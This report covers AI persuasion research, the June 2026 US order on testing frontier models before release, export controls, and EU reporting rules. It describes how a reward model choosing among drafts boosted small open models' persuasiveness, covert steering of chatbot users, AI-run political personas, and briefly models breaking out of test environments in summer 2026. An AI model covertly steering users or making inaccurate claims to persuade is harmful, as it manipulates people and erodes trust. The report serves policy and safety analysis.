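| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 points | Larger models were more accurate if later training was the same |
| A "reward model" that chose the replies of open models | 2.3 points | 2.2 points fewer accurate claims |
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | 3.5 points | 12.5 points fewer accurate claims |
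| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points | For the newer GPT-4o, 62% of claims accurate, against 78% with other instructions |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size and differed in their later training, known as post-training. The researchers' estimate of the effect of size implies that a developer would need about 160 times as much computing power to gain 3.5 points from scale alone. A developer can therefore make a model much more persuasive in an update without changing its name.

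The reward model was a separate system trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked one. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o. Someone without a frontier model could use the same method, and companies could not prevent this by restricting their own chatbots.

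Personalisation added only 0.4 points, although many people had feared it most. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that messages tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But the models in Hackenburg and colleagues' trials had only people's initial opinions and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and party. A chatbot that remembers years of private conversations would have much more information to use.

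The most persuasive conversations contained the most checkable claims. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model using the best combination of methods would shift opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. Nearly 30 per cent of that model's claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, because a model told to invent information was no more persuasive. David Rand, one of the senior researchers, suspects that a model pushed to supply more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones.

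Using facts may not always be the best way to persuade. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave seven newer models the same instruction to use information and found no overall benefit. The instruction made Claude and Grok more persuasive, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20 percentage points to 11.

### Experiments on voters

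In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin and colleagues tested chatbots that argued for one of the two leading candidates on voters before three national elections. In the United States, where 2,306 people took part, the chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Donald Trump, according to Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, it moved voters who opposed its candidate by about 10 points. The American effect may have been smaller because voters already knew both candidates well.

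News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reports that about one in ten opponents in Canada and Poland changed their voting intention, as did one in 25 in the United States. Intentions stated in a survey may not match how people vote. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) also notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. None had to hear from the other side before answering. In all three countries, the models made more inaccurate claims when they argued for candidates on the right.

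### AI against debaters and canvassers

Until 2026, it was unclear whether AI was more persuasive than skilled human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared frontier models with several groups of human persuaders, including debaters. The debaters, four of whom were world champions, helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win £1,000.

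| Persuader | Shift in opinion, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | About 9.7 points |
| AI without limits | About 13 to 14 points |

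The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. They used more facts afterwards, but their results improved too little to rule out chance. The AI lost its lead only when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a debater. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. The AI made about 37 checkable claims in a normal conversation and 12 under these limits.

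These results show that AI has a large advantage in typed conversation, a format that suits it. Canvassers usually work face to face, where nobody can deliver 37 facts in a few minutes, and a voter may trust a neighbour more than a stranger on a screen. Even so, the AI was more persuasive without any unusual psychological skill. People were also very poor at noticing when it was wrong, as the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they felt that their partner had lied.

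### From opinions to actions

Campaigns ultimately want people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with AI, lasting about seven minutes, raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second.

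The chatbot versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Telling the chatbot to give information about the issue worked very well for changing opinions, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. Mixing all the strategies was the most effective, at 23.7 points. Opinions shifted mainly among people who disagreed, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised.

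The researchers conclude that attitude trials may be a poor guide to behaviour. Their correlations, 0.05 and 0.18, support this, but one experiment included only 15 versions of the chatbot and the other only eight, so a moderate correlation could easily have been missed. The evidence that the best strategies differ is stronger.

In the contest with human persuaders, people could also give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers by about 7 pence. Signing a petition and giving away part of a small bonus require little sacrifice, so neither result shows that a chatbot could get people to do something that requires much more, such as leaving a job or joining a violent movement.

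### How long the effects last

Much of the persuasive effect disappears within weeks. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36 and 42 per cent of it remained after a month. In the voter study, about a third of the effect in the United States remained after the same period. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, reports a slower decline, with 57 per cent left after five weeks. The effect of a campaign video in the same trial faded at almost the same rate.

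The longest follow-up comes from the contest with debaters and canvassers. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 participants again after 5 to 10 months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. If the effects had kept fading at the rate seen in the first month, nothing measurable would have remained, so a small part of the change seems to be durable. The effect on donations was gone when the researchers offered people a new choice about four and a half months later.

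*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) also reports changes in moral judgements that lasted more than two weeks, although the samples were small. Effects of this length matter for elections because a campaign that talks to voters in the final week needs them to last only a few days. They matter less for a slow effort to change a country's values, unless the same people keep returning to the chatbot.

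### Why the effect shrinks outside the laboratory

In nearly all these trials, researchers pay people to have a political conversation. Outside a trial, a message must reach people before it can persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested both steps in ordinary use. They built a chatbot with web search and other common features, and 3,160 Americans used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot argued against some users' opinions of universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others used an unaltered chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

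Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden campaign would have shifted the result by about 1 percentage point, with an interval that includes zero, and the open conversation would have shifted it by 21 points.

Both steps failed. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people it was meant to persuade never saw the subject, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. The arguments also had little effect on those who saw them. Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.068 standard deviations on people who received at least one argument, only a fifth of what the open conversation achieved. These arguments were passing remarks in chats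 about something else, a much weaker treatment than a sustained argument.

Making the chatbot push harder would have been risky. Even with its restrained approach, people found it slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and users noticed quickly. People also rarely give a chatbot a natural opening for political persuasion. About 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues.

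This experiment is the best evidence on covert persuasion by a chatbot's owner, but it tested only one method, changing the chatbot's instructions without retraining it. A company might persuade more effectively by training a model to persuade or by choosing biased sources for its answers. Participants also knew they were in a study. On the other hand, opinions on basic income should be easier to move than opinions on abortion or a presidential candidate.

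Getting people to talk to a chatbot also costs money. In 2025 Chen and colleagues advertised a political chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered people a dollar to talk to it. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 wrote at least two messages. Based on this and other recruitment methods, the researchers estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot, compared with $100 with a video advertisement.

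That comparison favours the chatbot because it assumes that conversations work as well outside the laboratory as in it, while video advertisements keep only 1 per cent of their laboratory effect. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose the lowest guess from the 12 experts they asked, as a cautious assumption about advertising, and they acknowledge that their figure for the chatbot may be too favourable. At the experts' median guess of 14 per cent, advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot. Campaigns therefore have no clear reason, on these estimates, to replace their advertisements.

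Rival campaigns can use the same models, but a trial in which only one side argues doesn't measure the effect of opposing arguments. When both sides have equally good chatbots, much of the effect may cancel out, although a side that gets better models first would have an advantage for a while. Hackenburg and colleagues also raise the possibility that everyone will depend on a few suppliers, which would gain power because they can decide which positions their models will argue for.

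### Companions, fake accounts and fraud

The strongest counterargument is that AI could have a large effect without superhuman skill if people spent enough time with it, as they might with romantic companions. *Risks from AI persuasion*, a forum post, makes this case, reasoning that friends and partners probably influence us far more than strangers do. The eight-week experiment tested part of this idea, and its results are mildly reassuring, since people who trusted the chatbot more were not clearly easier to persuade. But that chatbot was a practical assistant that people had used for only a few weeks. No trial has covered a companion that someone confides in every night for two years.

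Scale can also make small effects important. If a third of voters used the same chatbot and it shifted their support for a proposal by 1 percentage point, the overall result would move by about a third of a point, enough to decide only a very close vote. Many small shifts on different issues would be harder to notice in any single poll, but independent testers could look for them by asking chatbots the same political questions every week.

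Fake accounts don't need people to open a conversation, because they operate where people already are. In April 2025 Anthropic described a commercial operation that had used Claude to run more than 100 political personas on X and Facebook. The operators used Claude to write posts and to decide when each persona should comment, like or share. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users, but none of their content went viral. By 2026 campaigns and covert operations were reportedly using AI to hold two-way conversations with the public, according to Hackenburg and colleagues.

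These cases show that operators find AI useful, but they give little evidence of whether it changes people's opinions. Likes and replies don't show that anyone changed their mind, and the people who interact with a political account may already agree with it. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message from the same model, so an account that only posts gives up some of AI's advantage. Such an account might still influence people by making an opinion look popular, an effect that trials of one person and one chatbot can't detect. Operators may gain more from cheaper labour, as the hackers who used Claude Code did, than from better arguments.

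An average effect across thousands of volunteers is the wrong measure of fraud risk, because a fraudster needs to deceive only a few people. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup paid out about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were AI-generated fakes. The fraudsters had to imitate the right people and make the request seem normal, not win an argument about policy. Of the trials, the donation experiment comes closest to fraud because people gave away real money, but the sums were tiny and the charity was genuine. A better test would measure how often people comply with a harmless imitation of a scam, and how much an attacker would have to spend on each success.

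### How companies treat the risk

OpenAI used to track persuasion alongside hacking and biological weapons, and rated its o1 model a medium risk for persuasion. Chen and colleagues criticised that rating because it relied mainly on how persuasive people thought the model's messages were. Such judgments rarely match the actual change in opinion.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories in its Preparedness Framework, the rules that decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. The company said persuasion didn't fit the framework's criteria, which concern severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules on political use and its investigations of misuse, and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions.

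In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. The company said the addition built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also lists harmful manipulation as a risk.

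OpenAI has a reasonable case for controlling how people use its models rather than what the models can do, since persuasive skill can also raise money for a charity or talk someone out of a conspiracy theory. But this works only while the company can see how people use the model. It offers no protection against an open-weight model paired with a reward model, or against a company that decides to steer its own users. Google DeepMind's approach at least requires someone to ask whether a new model has become much more manipulative. However, it doesn't define "substantially" with a number, and trial results differ greatly depending on whether people receive an open argument or a passing remark.

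In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, who considered false information one of the five most severe risks. The top risk was AI with dangerous capabilities, but that category includes hacking and weapons design as well as persuasion, so the ranking doesn't show how much persuasion worried them.

### Whether there has been a jump

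The best evidence for a jump comes from two sets of trials by overlapping teams at Yale. In December 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a three-minute video each raised support for cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points. A later trial found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than short campaign advertisements. By August 2025, four newer models were clearly more persuasive than short videos, with an average effect of 20 points on the same tuition question, compared with 13.5 for a video. Chen and colleagues attribute the increase to recent gains in the models' general abilities.

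Some of the newer chatbots' advantage may have come from better elicitation. The earlier chatbots followed instructions based on canvassers' training materials, which emphasized listening and building rapport. The 2025 British experiments found that "deep canvassing" instructions of this kind made models less persuasive than simply telling them to be as persuasive as possible. The newer chatbots were given simpler instructions or asked to provide facts, and they typically wrote more than 600 words in a conversation, compared with fewer than 300 for the earlier ones. An older model with the new instructions might have closed part of the gap, but the later trials didn't include one.

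General ability is also a poor guide to persuasiveness. Grok 4 had one of the highest scores on Humanity's Last Exam when it came out in July 2025, yet it was usually the least persuasive model in these trials. A change in trial design can also easily look like a change in ability. Grok 4 shifted opinion on the minimum wage by 12.7 points in August and by 10.7 in a slightly different trial in November, although the model version was the same.

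AI has become more persuasive, and by 2026 it could be more persuasive than skilled people in typed conversation. It is impossible to say whether this was a capability jump, because nobody has given the same test to each generation of models for long enough to establish a trend. The clearest sudden gain came with the update to GPT-4o, and researchers found it only because they happened to compare two versions. The one large field experiment found an effect close to zero.

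A convincing warning would require repeating the same trial whenever a major model appears, with the same questions, the same kind of participants and the same human competitors. A gain of several points in one generation would then be meaningful evidence of a jump. A higher score on the day of the trial would be less worrying than hidden persuasion that works nearly as well as open argument, effects that stay strong for months, or success in getting people to take costly or harmful actions. The danger would also increase if the number of people who discuss politics with chatbots rose sharply, even without any improvement in the models.

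Thresholds for persuasion are harder to agree on than thresholds for hacking or biology, because opinion changes by degrees, while an exploit either works or fails and a novice either produces a virus in the laboratory or doesn't. No number of points separates legitimate argument from dangerous persuasion, and a model can move someone 10 points by telling the truth. Evaluators also disagree about whom a model should have to persuade in a test. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) measures how often one AI model persuades another, and nearly all the models it covers succeeded more than half the time. That test is quick and cheap, but nobody knows whether a model that sways other models will also sway voters. A trial with people needs thousands of participants, and a follow-up on lasting effects takes months, so a developer that wanted an answer before release would usually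 have to rely on weaker evidence.

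## The American order of June 2026 on testing models before release

Eight weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, President Trump signed an order meant to let the American government test such models before they become widely available. Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instructs federal agencies but leaves AI developers free to decide whether to cooperate. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview had alarmed both Washington and Silicon Valley, and that any binding rules would have to come from Congress.

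### From a reporting rule to testing agreements

In October 2023 President Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. It required developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, now lists it as defunct.

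The old rule applied while a company was training a model, whether or not the company meant to release it. But computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Officials reading a report on the training of Mythos Preview might have learned that Anthropic was building a large model, but not that it would be unusually good at hacking, since Anthropic had not trained it specifically for that. Later updates can also add abilities with little extra computing power, as when one made GPT-4o more persuasive.

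The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has run most of the government's known tests of frontier models. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Like its British counterpart, it depends on voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models, according to Tech Newsday's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to share AI models with U.S. government* (2026). The May agreements let officials test models with some safeguards reduced or removed. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described them as a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation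 first.

CAISI's position then weakened. The June order doesn't mention it, and the Commerce Department has only a consulting role in the new tests. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing a *Wall Street Journal* story with unnamed sources, reports that officials told CAISI the same month to stop publishing its reviews while agencies put the order into effect. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, still published the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July. But Kimi is a Chinese model, so this is little evidence that the public will see results for American ones.

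### How the order is supposed to work

The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the civilian cyber defence agency) until 1 August to develop a classified set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model meets that threshold, after consulting the head of CISA, the president's cyber and science advisers, and Pentagon officials. The agencies can share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

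By the same date, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask whether a model it is still building would count as covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules meant to protect the developer's trade secrets and stop the model leaking. The government and the developer then jointly choose "trusted partners", who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

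The order counts the 30 days back from the release to those trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as coming before public release. The two dates can be far apart in a staged launch. Selected organisations received Mythos Preview nine weeks before the public could use a model of its class. Thirty days is the maximum, and the order sets no minimum.

Trump was about to sign a nearly identical order in late May, and had invited leading AI executives, but abruptly postponed it, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). *Trump signs AI order after delay* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the government's review period shrank from 90 days to 30, which *Politico* described as a victory for the industry.

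A longer period would have had drawbacks as well as benefits for the government. METR observed, in discussing biological safeguards, that companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. A 90-day period would often have forced developers to hand over an unfinished model or hold back a finished one for months, and even 30 days could force that choice. Testing an early version gives more notice but may miss abilities that appear late in training.

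The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises the government to require a licence, permit or advance clearance before someone develops or releases a model. A developer can therefore decline to take part, or take part and then release its model on schedule whatever the tests show.

### Help for people who fix software

Much of the order concerns cyber defence. It gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the president's cyber adviser. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can choose whether to take part. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the groups that scan software for flaws, check that reported flaws are real, decide which to fix first, and help distribute the patches.

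The Glasswing backlog shows why this could be useful. A single body that removed duplicates and false alarms could save volunteer maintainers a lot of work. But somebody still has to write the patches, and the order includes no new money for that. It directs budget officials to look for existing grants that could go to people developing AI tools for detecting flaws, which was already moving faster than patching.

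A less noticed instruction, which may matter more to small organisations, requires CISA to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". These organisations had almost no access to the best models in the months after the Mythos announcement. The order does not specify who would pay for access or who would install the patches at a hospital with no security staff.

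### A framework that the public can't read

On 3 August, the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials went through the framework with companies but did not publish it. The order classifies the tests and the threshold but not the framework. Defending the decision, an official said that just because something is unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

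People briefed on the meetings told Axios some of what the framework contains. They said it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, few employees could use it, and detailed logs would record who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to their public release, so the government seems to have valued accurate testing over early testing.

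It is less clear who has joined. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement, while smaller developers complained that they had been left out. The AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants. Meta joined late; in June the White House was still urging it to submit its models for review, according to *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026).

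The framework was still unpublished when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared on 10 September. No designation of a covered frontier model is publicly known, but the NSA can make one without announcing it.

### The June ban on foreign access

On 12 June, ten days after the administration signed a voluntary order, its Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The requirement covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed the letter to Bloomberg Government, in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The directive led Anthropic to switch both models off for everyone.

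The department relied on export controls, which restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad. It cited a 2018 law on emerging technologies and a rule meant to keep goods from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown considers both uses unprecedented. It notes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. In three published opinions, the department had also said that using software over the internet is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the department control remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

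On 26 June the department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored the model to a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The restriction on Fable 5 stayed in place until 30 June, when the department withdrew all the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required", in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

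Some observers suspected a political motive. In February Trump had told agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused contract terms that would have allowed their use for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation the company is challenging in court. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Dean Ball, who had briefly worked for the administration, could not tell whether the June directive was aimed at Anthropic or was simply extreme hawkishness. Others thought Anthropic had brought the directive on itself by advertising how dangerous its models were. Anthropic held that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a law with clear, public procedures.

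### Mythos Preview as a test of the design

If the order had been in force at the start of 2026 and Anthropic had chosen to take part, the agencies could have had Mythos Preview from 8 March, 30 days before Anthropic gave it to its partners on 7 April. That is enough time for serious testing, since Britain's AISI needed only four days in November to run GPT-6.2 Astra through its hardest network. The NSA could also have tried the model on classified systems, as it later did, and learned something that no outside tester could.

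By 7 April, officials would probably have known that the model could build exploits far better than its predecessor. CISA, which was still waiting for access two weeks after the actual announcement, would have taken part from the beginning. The government could have warned operators of critical systems and started repairing its own systems. It could also have helped to choose the first organisations to get the model, a choice Anthropic made itself.

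Thirty days would not have been enough to make most software safe, since most of the flaws Anthropic reported still had no known patch months later. But they would have given the government a head start on planning and the most urgent repairs.

The review might also have tested an earlier, less capable version of the model. AISI found that a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview could break into an industrial network that the first had failed to breach. The order does not provide for a second review when a developer improves a model it has already shown to the government, though the unpublished framework may do so.

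If Anthropic had declined, the order would have given officials no way to examine the model. They would have struggled even to designate it as covered, because designation depends on tests that require access. An agency can buy access to a model that is on public sale, but Mythos Preview was not.

Officials would then have had to look for other leverage. Export controls worked within hours in June, but they stopped the public from using a model that Anthropic had already released, and they rested on a doubtful reading of the law. The government can also threaten its contracts with a company, but this matters less if the company sells mainly to private customers. Quiet requests may work better. On the day of the partial exemption for Mythos 5, another developer, which had already shown officials what its new models could do, announced that it was releasing them first to a small group of partners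 at the government's request. Neither side had a finished framework, so such cooperation can happen without one, but only if the developer wants to stay on good terms with the government.

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but backed by substantial new institutions, which seems right. After June, any developer deciding whether to submit a model knew that the government might act anyway. That threat could encourage companies to take part, but it could also make them wary of showing officials anything that might justify a ban.

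### Speed, trust and secrecy

The best argument for a voluntary process is that it could start quickly. The agencies produced a framework in 60 days, while a law would have had to pass a divided Congress and survive court challenges. A voluntary framework is also easier to revise, which matters because models were improving so fast that rules written around the abilities of early 2026 might have been out of date before they took effect.

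Cooperation also gives officials help and information that are hard to compel. A developer's engineers know how to get the best performance from their model, and a government tester who receives only the minimum that a law requires may get much less from it. Companies are more likely to share an unfinished product and their worries about it if they trust that neither will reach a competitor. The administration also wants to protect the industry's lead. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way both to strengthen cyber defences and to keep the United States ahead in AI.

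There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. Published test questions can end up in training data, and a developer could tune a model to score just below a published threshold. Tests based on real weaknesses in government networks would also help attackers. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) accepts that some secrecy may be unavoidable.

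These reasons don't justify hiding the procedure. A hacker would learn little from knowing how long a review lasts, who can qualify as a trusted partner, or whether a company must report an updated model. AISI publishes its results and describes its tests in general terms without giving attackers instructions. American allies have a particular interest in these details because Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand joined American agencies in June in warning about frontier models. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes that allies outside the process have to guess how the administration will carry out its policy. Axios also reported that it was unclear in August whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner.

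### No outside check on the NSA

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) objects that the NSA's director has authority both to set the standard and to decide whether a model meets it. If the tests are badly designed, nobody outside has the information to point this out. Outsiders also can't tell whether the threshold has changed. An agency could quietly raise it under pressure from industry, or lower it to get access to more models.

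The NSA has its own interest in seeing the best hacking model early, because it both breaks into foreign networks and protects American ones. The order calls for limits on how the government uses the models it receives, but those limits are not public. A rival government may well assume that the NSA uses the 30 days to find new ways into its networks, and that suspicion could make a crisis more dangerous.

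The federation proposes that the Pentagon appoint independent assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. It also proposes that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, which the order does not specify. Government agencies with security clearance would still make the final decisions. An extra assessor would use some of the time in an already short review, but it could check the design of the tests before any model arrived. This would address the lack of outside scrutiny without publishing anything an attacker could use, though it would not help with a developer that chose not to take part.

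### Jumps that the process would miss

The order's tests cover only hacking, and only some of the ways in which a hacking ability can appear or spread.

| Kind of gain | Would the government get early notice? |
|---|---|
| A closed model becomes much better at hacking | Yes, if its developer takes part |
| An update to a tested model adds a new hacking ability | Only if the developer offers the update for review |
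| An open model makes a frontier hacking ability widely available | No, because the framework excludes open models |
| Someone discovers a hacking ability in a model already on sale | No, because the early access comes before release |
| A model becomes much more useful for biological weapons or manipulation | Not from these tests, though a CAISI agreement might help |
| A company builds a powerful model and keeps it for its own use | No, because no release date starts the 30 days |

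Review before publication would be most valuable for open models, because the developer can still change its mind. Excluding them is understandable, since the government could not recall an open model after publication and many of the best are Chinese. But on the leaked account, an American company that planned to publish a model as capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro would also fall outside the framework.

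Models that companies use only internally are a harder problem. A developer can use an unreleased model for its own research for months, during which it could be stolen or do damage. In the incidents of summer 2026, models reached real systems from inside their developers' test environments, and a review shortly before release would have come too late to prevent this.

A second voluntary agreement partly fills that gap. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders or founders of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a two-page accord (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Under the accord, which covers biological and chemical dangers as well as hacking, companies should monitor their models' abilities both during training and after release. An internal team and then an outside auditor should check that the controls work,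 and an independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord is broader than the June order in every respect except reporting. Its reports go to the company's own board, so a board could learn of a dangerous new ability months before release without having to tell the government. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

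## Legal duties to tell governments, in the European Union and the American states

The companies that signed the September accord promised to report dangerous abilities to their own boards. But the European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require developers to report to a public authority. None of these laws requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. The laws help with a capability jump only if officials get the reports early enough, and with enough information, to act.

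### Which models the European rules cover

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models advanced enough to cause large-scale harm across the Union. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations as six times the model's parameters times the tokens in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, would just cross the threshold (6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁵). The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or reach are comparable.

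A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs well in advance, so the Act's explanatory recitals assume that they can give notice before training ends. The developer must also test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The Act's only deadline for those reports is "without undue delay" (Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

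A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out the details. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the law. Signatories must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion under its own rules, but signing the code committed it to assessing that risk again.

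Each signatory to the Code writes a safety framework that divides risk into tiers, and estimates when it will have a model above the highest tier it has already reached. Of the legal texts described here, the Code comes closest to requiring companies to forecast a capability jump. Signatories run lighter tests during training and give the AI Office a full report on the model by the time of release, or up to 15 working days later if they hand over an interim version first. They must also send a first report on an incident within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must assign four separate jobs within the company, from owning a risk to checking independently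 that others have managed it.

### How scientists can raise an alarm

Under Article 90 of the AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a warning that doesn't depend on the developer.

The panel first needs reason to suspect that a model either poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at the level of the Union (*Article 90*) or meets the conditions for systemic risk, perhaps without its developer having said so. The panel doesn't need proof. It can collect information on its own initiative, and it can ask the Commission to request documents from the developer on its behalf.

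The panel then votes, and an alert needs a simple majority of all members, or at least 31 of the 60, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*. The majority is required because an alert may have consequences for the developer, according to the recital of the implementing regulation reproduced by Springlex (2025). The written alert must give a contact at the company, the facts and the reasons, and the panel sends it to the AI Office through a secure interface.

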